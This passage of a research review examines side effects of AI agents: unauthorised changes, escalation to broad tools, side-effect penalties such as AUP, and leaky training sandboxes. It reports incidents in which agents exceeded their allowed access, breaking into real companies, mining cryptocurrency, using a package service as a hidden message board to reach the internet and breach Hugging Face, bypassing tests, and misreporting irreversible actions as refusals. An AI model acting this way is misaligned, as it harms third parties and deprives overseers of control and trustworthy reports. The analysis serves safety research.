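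The rates also depend on what counts as authorised. Counting only changes visible outside the company halves the overall rate to 7.6%, though the ranking of the models stays similar. Three people judged a sample of 106 changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those. They reached no clear majority on the other 28, so even people who know exactly what an agent did can disagree about whether it was allowed.

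The researchers told three of the models to ask before sending anything outside the company or changing anything the user hadn't named. This broad rule reduced the rate of unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, even though it didn't list specific combinations of tools. It also lowered the share of goals achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points, partly because the test ended when an agent asked a question.

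### What happens when an agent gets more tools

Wang and Huang propose testing Proposition 2 directly by giving the same model increasingly large sets of tools and measuring the quality of its work in dimensions that the evaluation ignores. Nobody appears to have published this test in full. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) built software that calculates a version of Wang and Huang's index of which dimensions an agent is likely to neglect, but tested it on reward models that score written answers, not on agents with different numbers of tools.

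The closest experiment is in *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that look up more private data than a request requires. For example, a user might ask a banking agent for an update on their finances, and the agent might fetch their transactions, savings, cards and account details as well as the balance. *OVERACT* kept the requests the same, gave the agents 4, 6, 12, 24, 36 or 48 tools, and divided the number of tools an agent called by the number it needed.

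This ratio rose until there were 24 tools and then levelled off, at 1.97 with 24 tools and 2.00 with 36, although the number of possible pairs more than doubled, from 276 to 630. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent calls any tool that seems relevant enough to the request, and that most of the added tools did not seem relevant enough. Many came from unrelated areas, such as smart-home controls alongside a question about banking. The ratio was much higher when the researchers added only tools from the same area. It rose from 3.60 with 10 tools to 4.21 with 15, but showed no clear further increase with 20.

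These results count against side effects growing with the number of pairs of tools, at least for this kind of side effect. But the agents were only retrieving data, and nobody was training them to maximise a score while the number of tools changed. Even if side effects per request level off, the total across requests can keep growing. An agent with 48 tools may misuse only one or two per request, but different ones each time, and a protected list has to cover them all.

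The same study found that permission lists worked well only when they were exact. With a list of precisely the tools a request needed, the ratio fell to 0.96, and the agents still called nearly all the necessary tools. When the list included extra tools, the agents made extra calls roughly in proportion. A company that allows a few more tools than necessary should therefore expect its agent to use them. These unnecessary calls needn't be harmful. Reviewers considered 71% of a sample unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% welcome.

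Several other experiments compare the same models with and without tools. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models simple factual questions, then asked them again with one related but unnecessary tool available. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. One model could say what an anemometer is when it had no tools, but given a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

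The added tool made the models worse at something unrelated to it, which resembles what Wang and Huang predict, but the cause seems to be different. Some models apparently took the tool as a limit on what they were allowed to answer, and a short instruction that it wasn't recovered most of the lost answers. The effect also varied widely between models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, while Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing.

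Tools can also weaken refusals. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), models that handle both images and text failed to refuse harmful requests 5.7 percentage points more often, on average, when they could use tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two small models that refused certain requests in text but carried out forbidden actions once they had tools. Some increase in forbidden actions was inevitable, because a model without tools can't take any. Neither comparison shows whether an additional tool adds more risk when a model already has many.

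### Moving to broader tools

There is better evidence that agents switch to a more powerful tool when a limited one stops working. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that could do the job alone. Three had narrow permissions and three had broad ones, such as administrator access or the power to skip an approval step. They then made the narrow tools fail with temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. The agent could try again, try another narrow tool, use a broad one, or give up.

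GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in 5 of the 544 tasks. It switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13 tasks, and after trying two in 35, even though a third narrow tool was still available. This directly shows displacement, here towards channels with wider reach. Testing only the model's first choices would have found less than a tenth of these cases.

GPT-5.2 was among the more careful models, with a total rate just under 10%. Six of the eleven models used a broad tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks, and the small model Qwen3-8B did so in 65%. The experiment doesn't show that agents would respond the same way to an explicit prohibition, because the faults were not safety rules. The agents were also allowed to use every tool, and a person whose first two tools had failed might reasonably have done the same. The experiment does show that disabling a narrow tool can make an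 agent more dangerous if a broader one remains available.

Training against harmful requests didn't reliably reduce unnecessary use of broad tools. In one small model, it lowered the harmfulness score on a standard test from 41.9% to 6.7%, but unnecessary use of broad tools rose from 50% to 61%. Yang and colleagues had more success rewarding models for trying the narrow tools first, which reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary use from 65% to 27% with little loss of general ability.

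Agents also choose broad tools when nothing has failed. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on email, shopping and file-management tasks, with 56 to 62 tools in each area. The models first had to choose a skill, a set of written instructions for a type of task, and failed in 36% to 53% of cases, mostly by choosing a broader one than they needed. Even when given the right skill, they chose tools outside the minimum necessary set in 44% to 61% of cases. This standard is strict because it counts any tool outside that set as a failure, even a harmless one. The failure rate reached 92% when a broad option looked quicker or simpler than a series of narrow steps.

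In many of these tasks, combining several narrow tools was safer than using a single tool that did everything. Li and colleagues designed the broad tools to need fewer details from the agent, as broad tools often do in practice. For example, an agent has to specify which email to archive, but it may not have to specify anything to reorganise the whole mailbox. A company that replaces fifty narrow tools with one broad tool reduces the number of pairs of tools from 1,225 to zero, but it may well give its agent more ways to cause damage.

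## Can one penalty cover many side effects at once?

An environment with thousands of channels may not need thousands of protections, because many side effects close off options. If the cloud-bill agent deletes the backups, the company can no longer restore its website, recover a customer's lost order or move safely to another provider. A penalty for closing off options could discourage the deletion even if nobody had thought to protect backups. If most serious side effects work this way, the effective dimension of the harm is low however many channels there are, and one penalty might cover most of it.

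Researchers developed penalties of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split a side-effect penalty into a baseline and a deviation measure. The baseline is the state of the world used for comparison, and the deviation measure quantifies how far the agent has moved the world from it. The agent loses more reward as the deviation grows.

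One possible deviation measure is how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline. But an agent that has broken one vase can never get back, so breaking another ninety-nine costs it nothing more. Relative reachability instead takes every possible state of the world and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

(1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0).

Here *N* is the number of states, and *R*(*x*, *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *s*. It ranges from 0 if the agent can't get there to 1 if it is already there. Each additional broken vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty keeps growing.

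A poor choice of baseline can lead the agent to cause harm. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the dish away, because the world can't return to that state once the customer has eaten the sushi. In another test, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, it saves the vase, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems.

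### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability takes a lot of computation because it involves every pair of states, and a world with a billion states has a billion billion pairs. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a method, known as AUP, that replaces the states with a small set of auxiliary goals. The agent doesn't pursue these goals but should stay equally able to pursue them.

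For each auxiliary goal *i*, the agent learns *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), the total reward it could earn for that goal if it took action *a* in state *s* and then did its best. Later rewards count for slightly less. If ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step, the penalty for an action is

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises its ordinary reward *R* minus a scaled version of the penalty:

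*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

The division turns the penalty into a proportion of what the agent could achieve anyway, and λ sets how cautious it is.

In an invented example, the cloud-bill agent has two auxiliary goals, restoring last month's website and handling a rush of visitors. Each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and λ is 1.

| Action | Reward for the saving | Change in value of restoring the site | Change in value of handling a rush | Scaled penalty | Total |
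| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete backups | 0.30 | −10 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Delete idle servers | 0.10 | 0 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Press suppliers for discounts | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The agent leaves the backups alone but presses the suppliers, because neither auxiliary goal depends on the suppliers' goodwill. If the company could rent extra servers at short notice only from a supplier that is still friendly, pressing suppliers would lower the value of handling a rush by, say, 5. The penalty would become 0.25, the total would fall to −0.05, and the agent would delete the idle servers instead, as the company wanted. The penalty would then protect goodwill although nobody listed it. How well AUP works therefore depends on how often the things people care about are connected in this way.

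AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, since this would only increase what it could achieve. In open deployment, an agent that opens fifty free accounts, finds an administrator's token or earns its own money becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so one penalty could discourage all three. The penalty would also discourage some of the savings the company wants, because spare cash helps with most goals too.

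The hope behind the method, according to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), is that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue random goals may also keep its ability to pursue the correct one, which people can specify later.

The first tests used five gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. Each contained one possible side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling an off-switch. AUP agents that planned ahead avoided all five. Agents using relative reachability failed two. Turner and colleagues attributed this to the method's baseline and to its not penalizing gains in reachability, and expected it to pass if it handled both as AUP does.

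Each auxiliary goal gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. In the crate test, five of these goals were enough to discourage the side effect. Turner and colleagues argued that if the values of different goals were unrelated, designers would have to generate an enormous number of random goals before one happened to discourage it.

This is good evidence that random goals can detect damage nobody described to the agent, but weaker evidence that a few goals can cover many kinds of damage at once. Each grid had only one side effect, so the agent could never avoid one by causing another.

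### The SafeLife experiments

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid, adding and removing living cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which are worth no points but are often fragile, and some levels have spawners that produce yellow cells at random.

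The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. To calculate it, a program runs a second copy of the level without the agent.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP in this game with a single auxiliary goal. Their agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high, and it was not deliberately connected to green cells. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal from different situations, then 3.9 million steps learning the task with the AUP penalty. (The two harder building tasks had slightly different schedules.) The paper compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without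 a penalty.

| Task | AUP agent's side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | AUP agent's reward compared with the unpenalised agent's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with random spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These results were impressive for the time, particularly on the task with spawners, where a cruder method that penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state usually left the agent with no reward. But on the three tasks without spawners, the cruder penalty prevented side effects about as well as AUP or better, although the agent usually got less reward.

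The agents were also tested on the levels they had trained on, typically eight per run. When Turner and colleagues trained agents on more levels, side effects tended to increase, but even the worst AUP setting did better than the unpenalised agent.

Their explanation is that the value of a state is heavily correlated across goals. Destroying a pattern lowers the best achievable result for many goals at once, so almost any one goal will register the damage. They also proved something related. If the agent can reliably move between two states in at most *k* steps in either direction, the value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between those states by at most

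(1 − γ^*k*) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. With SafeLife's γ of 0.97 and a *k* of 5, this is 14% of the largest possible difference. AUP therefore charges little for changes that the agent can easily undo. But a penalty that covers many side effects also has to charge a lot for changes the agent can't undo, and the proof doesn't establish that.

Some of the results are hard to reconcile with a strong correlation. One experiment used an auxiliary goal made from a random weighting of the image, without the network that compressed it. This goal removed 48% of side effects on the task with spawners but made only a slight difference on the other tasks. If almost any goal were enough, this one should have worked better, although it may have been harder to learn.

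Adding goals didn't help either. In the gridworlds, agents with more auxiliary goals had caused fewer side effects, so Turner and colleagues were surprised when agents with four or eight goals did poorly in SafeLife. A strong correlation would make extra goals redundant, but not harmful. The extra goals may also have been copies of the first, because each was a function of the network's output, which was a single number by default. If so, the result is little evidence about whether several different goals would help.

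### Many side effects of one kind

The SafeLife score measures only damage to green cells. A level can contain many green patterns, and the agent can destroy one without touching the rest. The experiments therefore show that one penalty can cover many channels of the same kind, but they can't show that it covers many kinds. A designer who knew about the green cells could have protected them all with one item on a list.

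Wainwright and Eckersley's results show that a single side-effect score can be misleading. They tried a penalty on any change from the starting state and scored damage to green and yellow cells separately. On the task of removing red cells with spawners present, a moderate penalty reduced the damage score for green cells from 0.28 to 0.23, which on its own would suggest that the penalty made the agent safer. But the score for yellow cells rose from 0.09, roughly what random variation alone would produce, to 0.91. The agent had an incentive to destroy new yellow cells as they appeared, because this brought the grid closer to its starting state.

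AUP wouldn't create that particular incentive, because it compares each action with doing nothing. But Turner and colleagues scored only green cells, so their experiments can't rule out a similar shift.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that one auxiliary goal is enough. If each goal's value were a weighted sum of the attributes, each goal would restrict the agent in only one of its *d* independent directions, as each constraint on averages does. In the other directions, the agent could offset a loss in one attribute with a gain in another. Designers would still need to know *d*, and even then the penalty would only discourage change, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 2 requires firm limits.

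Real values aren't weighted sums, and an agent with five or ten moves may find no combination whose effects cancel out. An agent with a command shell and a budget has far more combinations to try. Correlations that hold while an agent behaves normally may also weaken once it has a reason to look for exceptions. The SafeLife agents trained against the penalty for millions of steps, which is evidence in AUP's favour, but they had few ways to get around it.

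### Doing nothing on the live internet

AUP assumes that doing nothing is safe. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that an agent driving a car might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action. Similarly, if the cloud-bill agent is halfway through moving a database, stopping could be the worst thing it can do. One alternative is to compare the agent with one that always hands the decision to a person, a reference point that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) credits to Kosoy. That is safer, but it requires predicting what the person would decide. Current agents are also unreliable at doing nothing. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

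Delayed effects are also hard to penalize. In the off-switch gridworld, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it disables the switch at once, the AUP penalty before scaling is only 1, because an agent that waited one step could still disable it on the next. Comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250. The simplest version of AUP failed this test, and the version that passed looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. Nobody has a perfect model of the internet, and if the cloud-bill agent shortens backup retention, the harm may not appear until a disk fails months later.

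The agent must also learn the values of its auxiliary goals. In SafeLife, this took 1.1 million steps, or nearly 13 days at one action per second. The first 100,000 steps were random, which is a more serious problem because random actions in a live cloud account could do the damage that the penalty should prevent. The agent could practise in a sandbox, but it would learn nothing about channels that exist only outside it.

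Even perfect values would describe only what the agent could achieve. If the agent tells one supplier what a competitor charges, that competitor may lose business while the agent's own abilities stay the same.

### Penalties for language agents

Researchers have applied little of this work to language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied side effects in these agents by testing for them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses AUP as one part of a mathematical proof.

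The closest practical version comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, who replaced AUP's learned values with scores from a panel of overseers, such as smaller language models. This removes the need for a million practice steps. The agent proposes several actions, including a cautious baseline *a*₀, and the system chooses the one with the highest value of

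*U*(*s*, *a*) − λ Σ |*q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|,

where *U* is the agent's own rating and *q*ᵢ is the score from overseer *i*. The system raises λ after each harmful action and lowers it slightly after each harmless one. In their main experiment, with a target harm rate of 5%, a harmful action raised λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowered it by 0.015. These balance when one action in twenty is harmful, so the rate settles near the target as long as a high enough λ forces the agent back to a safe baseline.

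In that experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. About half the time, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers, each running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the patches. The least thorough patch served as the baseline.

| How the system chose a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
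| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty, with a 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The harm rates are close to the targets, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. A system could ignore them and use the most thorough patch on one in eleven problems, chosen at random, and the baseline on the rest. It would on average deploy a flaw 5% of the time and solve about 13.5% of the problems. With the overseers, the system solved 14.3%, which is two or three more problems out of 300. The test was hard, though, because the planted flaws resembled ordinary coding choices.

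The results were better in a text adventure game from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark whose annotations cover 13 kinds of ethical violation. Five overseers watched for broad problems such as harm and dishonesty. With a 15% target, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7% and reward did not drop. This is some evidence that a few general overseers can cover a longer list of violations, although Overman and Bayati report only the overall rate, not the rate for each kind. Their system also relied on that list. Another model used it to count the violations in each option, and the option with the fewest became the baseline.

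Their guarantee has the same gap as AUP. It assumes every action other than the baseline changes at least one overseer's score. If a harmful action gets the same score as the baseline from every overseer, no value of λ will rule it out. Overman and Bayati also say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since it controls a long-run average and learns from harm that has already happened.

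Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) measured side effects directly in *CAREFUL-Bench*. They ran 128 functions in simulated services, such as messaging and travel booking, and compared each service's state before and after. This let them identify the 49 functions that changed something without having to predict the changes. Deciding which changes were destructive still took judgement, and two people and two language models all agreed on only 38 of the 49. The method also needs a simulator, which an agent's designers won't have for most of the internet.

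Kovalenko and Redchych then added labels to the functions' descriptions to show which functions only read data, which are destructive and which are safe to repeat. The labels did not measurably change how well any of eight models performed. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five, in one case from 366 to 464. Such calls could also become much more common when a function the task needed was missing, because models used a destructive one instead. One small model made 17 in the standard version of 200 conversations and 129 in a version with missing functions, although that version added only one turn per conversation.

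Reversibility is another candidate for a general measure. *POLAR* (2026) scores tool calls from 0 to 1 by how fully someone could undo them, and gives 0 to any external side effect. A birthday greeting to a supplier and a leak of its prices would presumably both score 0, which is the same problem as with the hundred vases. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates actions that an agent can undo exactly, actions it can only compensate for, and actions it can neither undo nor compensate for. It concludes that the only way to reduce the losses from irreversible actions is to change the tools, for example by delaying the irreversible step.

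Instructing language agents to ask first has produced some of the best results so far of any general protection. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, this instruction cut unauthorised changes by more than half. For GPT-5.4, it reduced externally visible unauthorised changes from 12.2% of runs to none, though 5.2% of runs still contained one inside the company. Telling agents to list their planned changes before making them lowered task completion less than asking first did, but it clearly reduced unauthorised changes for only one of three models.

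Training agents to ask for confirmation may have side effects of its own. In earlier work, Kovalenko and Redchych trained add-ons to make small models ask before taking destructive actions. On a standard set of simulated services, the models made two to four times as many unnecessary changes with the add-ons as without them.

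## Is the number of channels low in sandboxed training?

Researchers tested side-effect penalties in gridworlds and SafeLife levels, which had few channels, all known to the people who built them. Companies train agents in more elaborate sandboxes, where the number depends on what one counts. Designers usually intend only a few channels in any single environment, but a model may encounter thousands across all its training environments. The number that physically exist can be higher still, because it includes any that the designers overlooked.

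The cloud-bill agent's sandbox, for example, has a configuration file that provides a few channels, and its designers intend the agent to have no others. But the same model may also have trained in two thousand other sandboxes, with shops, calendars and broken code. And if the machine that runs the sandbox has a working internet connection, the agent may be able to open free accounts and email suppliers, even though the designers didn't intend it to.

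### What designers put in one environment

Reinforcement learning takes a huge number of attempts, and live services are poorly suited to them because of cost, instability and the risk to privacy (*ParaAgent*, 2026). Developers therefore build substitutes for these services.

For coding tasks, the substitute is usually a container, a package that holds a copy of a software project and everything the project needs to run. The agent reads a bug description and edits the files, and a program then tests the result. For office work, developers imitate the software. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes mock tools that copy the inputs, outputs and rules of real business applications. *Let It Flow* (2025), from a team at Alibaba, describes an online shop built from real product catalogues, where an agent can search, choose options and place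 orders. The team also had language models play human users.

These copies can be detailed. *SentinelBench* (2026), which tests agents but doesn't train them, has ten simulated apps that share 100 fictitious people, with jobs, interests and profile photos. Other tools have no software behind them. Instead, a language model reads the agent's request and writes a plausible reply. *ParaAgent* draws on descriptions of 50,011 real tools, which a language model imitates this way.

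Each environment usually contains few tools. The 215 environments in *ProgAgent* (2026) have a median of six tools. *SynthTools* (2025) has 73,883 invented tools across 6,800 environments, or about 11 each. In an example from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an agent uses 15 tools to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou.

The trip planner has even fewer channels than tools. Fourteen of its fifteen tools only look things up, such as the hotels in a city, and the other submits the finished itinerary. The agent can change only its answer. It can't affect hotels or spend anyone's money, so its designers don't need a protected list.

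Harder tasks don't require more channels, either. *ProgAgent* kept the tools for each task the same and increased the amount of data behind them. In one set-up, the share of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro could solve within eight attempts fell from 95% to 42%. An agent could therefore get much better at such tasks without encountering a new kind of side effect.

A coding container is different because it comes with a command shell, so the agent can do almost anything to the files inside. Most of this is harmless because the container is a disposable copy, except for anything that affects the agent's reward. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's system for running training sandboxes and mentions an earlier agent that bypassed its tests. Amazon now leaves test-settings files out of the work it grades and runs the tests in a separate sandbox. The list of things to protect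 in a container can be short, but it has to include the grading.

Developers also have practical reasons to keep the number of channels low. The Alibaba team dropped training tasks that relied on outside services because usage limits and blocked addresses made the rewards unreliable.

### What a model meets over a whole training run

One model trains in many of these environments. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from Moonshot AI, describes more than 3,000 real MCP tools and 20,000 invented ones. The developers created thousands of agents and gave them different combinations of these tools. A simulator stood in for the tools and tracked what each agent changed. The developers then trained the model on the successful attempts. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar project, AgentScaler, which built its environments from 30,000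 software interfaces.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives a breakdown of its training tasks.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | What the agent works with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search services |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real software projects |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | A real programming notebook |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | 1,827 invented environments |

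Only 5% of the tasks took place in invented environments. In 59%, the agent used real search services, so it could send text it chose to a computer outside the sandbox. This channel is narrow, but it shows that designers don't always intend to isolate an agent completely during training.

The number of sandboxes can make training look more varied than it is. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that a later Moonshot model trained in 51 million sandboxes. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes tens of thousands running at once. But many sandboxes are copies of one another. Amazon created 3.1 million for 122 training runs in two weeks, an average of about 26,000 per run, and each run used only 24 to 88 different container images.

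Training in many narrow environments also exposes a model to fewer combinations of tools than training in one broad environment. If every environment in *SynthTools* had 11 tools, at most 374,000 pairs of tools would appear together. An agent with all 73,883 tools at once could combine them in 2.7 billion pairs. Most of those pairs would be unrelated, so the comparison exaggerates how much training leaves out. Still, a model could practise with every tool and never encounter a combination like the one that leaks a supplier's prices.

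Simulated tools may also cover only part of what agents meet in deployment. *GTM* (2025) compared the simulated tools in its training data with more than 39,000 real MCP tools on one marketplace and reported an overlap of over 20%. *GTM* treats this overlap as substantial, but it could equally mean that most of the real tools had no close simulated counterpart. The figure is rough because it comes from a map of how similar the tools' names and descriptions are, and tools with similar descriptions can have different side effects.

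Designers can complete all this training without writing a long protected list. For each of DeepSeek's invented environments, an AI agent wrote a separate program that checks whether the answer meets the task's conditions. Even thousands of these short checks don't form a list that covers everything an agent can reach at once in a live account, because each check applies in only one environment.

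### What physically exists

The figures so far describe environments as their designers understand them, and the true number of channels can be higher. A concept from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wrote many of Arbital's entries, helps explain why. He calls a domain rich if people can't search through all its best strategies and can't use what they know of its workings to rule out particular outcomes.

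Noughts and crosses is a narrow domain when treated as pure logic. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and a computer can check them all. When two people play at a table, the rules are the same but the domain is rich. One player could annoy the other into making a mistake, change a mark while the other looks away, or sabotage a camera so that the other seems to have cheated. Arbital lists similar tricks for chess and attributes them to how much most things in the real world affect one another.

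A sandbox's rules may allow only six tools, but the sandbox runs on a physical machine with an operating system, a network and other programs. Yan and colleagues report that the code Amazon's agents write shares an operating system kernel with other jobs on the same machine, and they don't claim that a sandbox is safe from malicious jobs running beside it.

But a physical connection is a channel only if the agent can use it. Arbital gives the example of a pebble thrown on Earth. It has a gravitational effect on the moon, but an AI probably couldn't use this to control anything there. Which connections an agent can use depends on its abilities, so a more capable agent can have more channels in the same sandbox.

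Arbital also mentions a possible solution, which is to restrict an AI's options so drastically that its domain becomes narrow. But people would need to know the restrictions had worked, and several companies have wrongly believed theirs had.

### Sandboxes with more channels than intended

At Amazon, a check found that all six sandboxes labeled "no outbound traffic" could reach the internet, because the usual version of the software attached the label without installing the block. Another check showed that an unrelated program on the same cluster of machines could run commands inside the agents' sandboxes, and in a grading sandbox it could have changed an agent's reward. Amazon's system now attaches the label only when it installs the block, and it protects each sandbox with its own access token. Because these protections came late, only two of the four groups of runs that Yan and colleagues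 studied had the outbound block on every sandbox, and none had the tokens.

*Let It Flow* describes agents at Alibaba that used unintended channels during training. The company's cloud firewall flagged the training servers for probing the internal network and sending traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. They then compared the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent ran code, and that the agent had started it. One agent opened a remote-access connection to an address outside the company. Agents also mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for training.

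The open channels were outbound traffic and the processors. The damage fell on Alibaba itself, which lost computing power and faced higher costs and legal risk. The team concluded that current models are "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability" and responded by creating training examples of safe behaviour.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an agent sacrifices other things because doing so raises its score. This case fits the model poorly because neither the mining nor the connection was necessary for the agents' tasks. *Let It Flow* calls them instrumental side effects of training, but it is unclear what goal they served.

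Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns tests, not training. The company's Claude models had to break into fictional organisations' computers and find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said that they had no internet access. In fact, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, the connection was open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. Three organisations were affected:

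- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
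- An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mostly believed everything they encountered was part of the exercise. It also said that Mythos 5 had gone too far regardless of what it believed, and that test environments increasingly need the same security standards as any other system that runs its models.

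OpenAI reported a very similar case, in which one of its models attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Irregular also ran that test, so the two companies' reports may not be independent evidence of how common such mistakes are.

The most serious case began in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the training of several research models in May and June 2026. Many of the environments were supposed to block internet access and contact between agents. But agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes use an internal service that stores software packages. On 12 May, an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and agents began using the service as a message board. By late May, an agent had also reached the internet through it.

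In July, OpenAI tested one of these models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The company's first statement, OpenAI (2026), describes the test environment as highly isolated, with network access only for installing packages. Agents used the package service to share their discoveries and get onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the tasks. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

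OpenAI called this a "warning shot", evidence that highly capable agents can work around technical controls unless proper safeguards are in place. It began building more isolated sandboxes and monitoring more of its training, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. A day before announcing its role in the breach, OpenAI had described a different model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

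### Configuration errors or a systematic undercount

Some commentators see these cases as ordinary security mistakes. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argues that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still determine the outcome. Gordon Rios of the company Magnitude told SC Media that the industry had spent far less time verifying what models can reach than making them more powerful.

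This explanation fits the Amazon and Anthropic cases well. In both, people knew that internet access was a channel but believed it was closed and failed to check. Such mistakes are easy to find by testing the connection from inside the sandbox, and Amazon's system now does this before it grades an agent's work. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler also cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

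Break-ins were rare in Anthropic's review, at about one run in 23,500. But this rate counts only the runs in which models used an opening to do harm, so it doesn't show how often openings existed. An agent that can finish its task with the tools it has may never try the other channels open to it. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the models attacked real companies after they had trouble reaching the fictional target. At OpenAI, 93% of the ExploitGym tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. A sandbox can therefore seem to have only its intended channels until designers add harder tasks.

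One run in 23,500 is about 43 runs in a million, so even a low rate adds up at the scale of modern training. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary coding tasks, which don't ask an agent to break into anything.

Designers are also likely to undercount channels, because tasks still appear to work when a channel is left open by mistake, and the mistake can last until someone tests for it or an agent exploits it. Blocking too much is easier to notice because some tasks stop working. Yan and colleagues ran 500 reference solutions to coding tasks under different conditions, and 11 received a different verdict when the sandbox blocked outbound traffic.

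The OpenAI case is the best evidence that intended counts are too low for capable agents, because a better check of the known channels might not have prevented it. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. Its designers provided the package service for installing software and apparently did not expect agents to communicate through it. Kemmerer's table would have pointed to this use, since one program could change the service's contents and another could read them. But the table could hardly have revealed the route to the internet, which depended on undiscovered flaws in the service.

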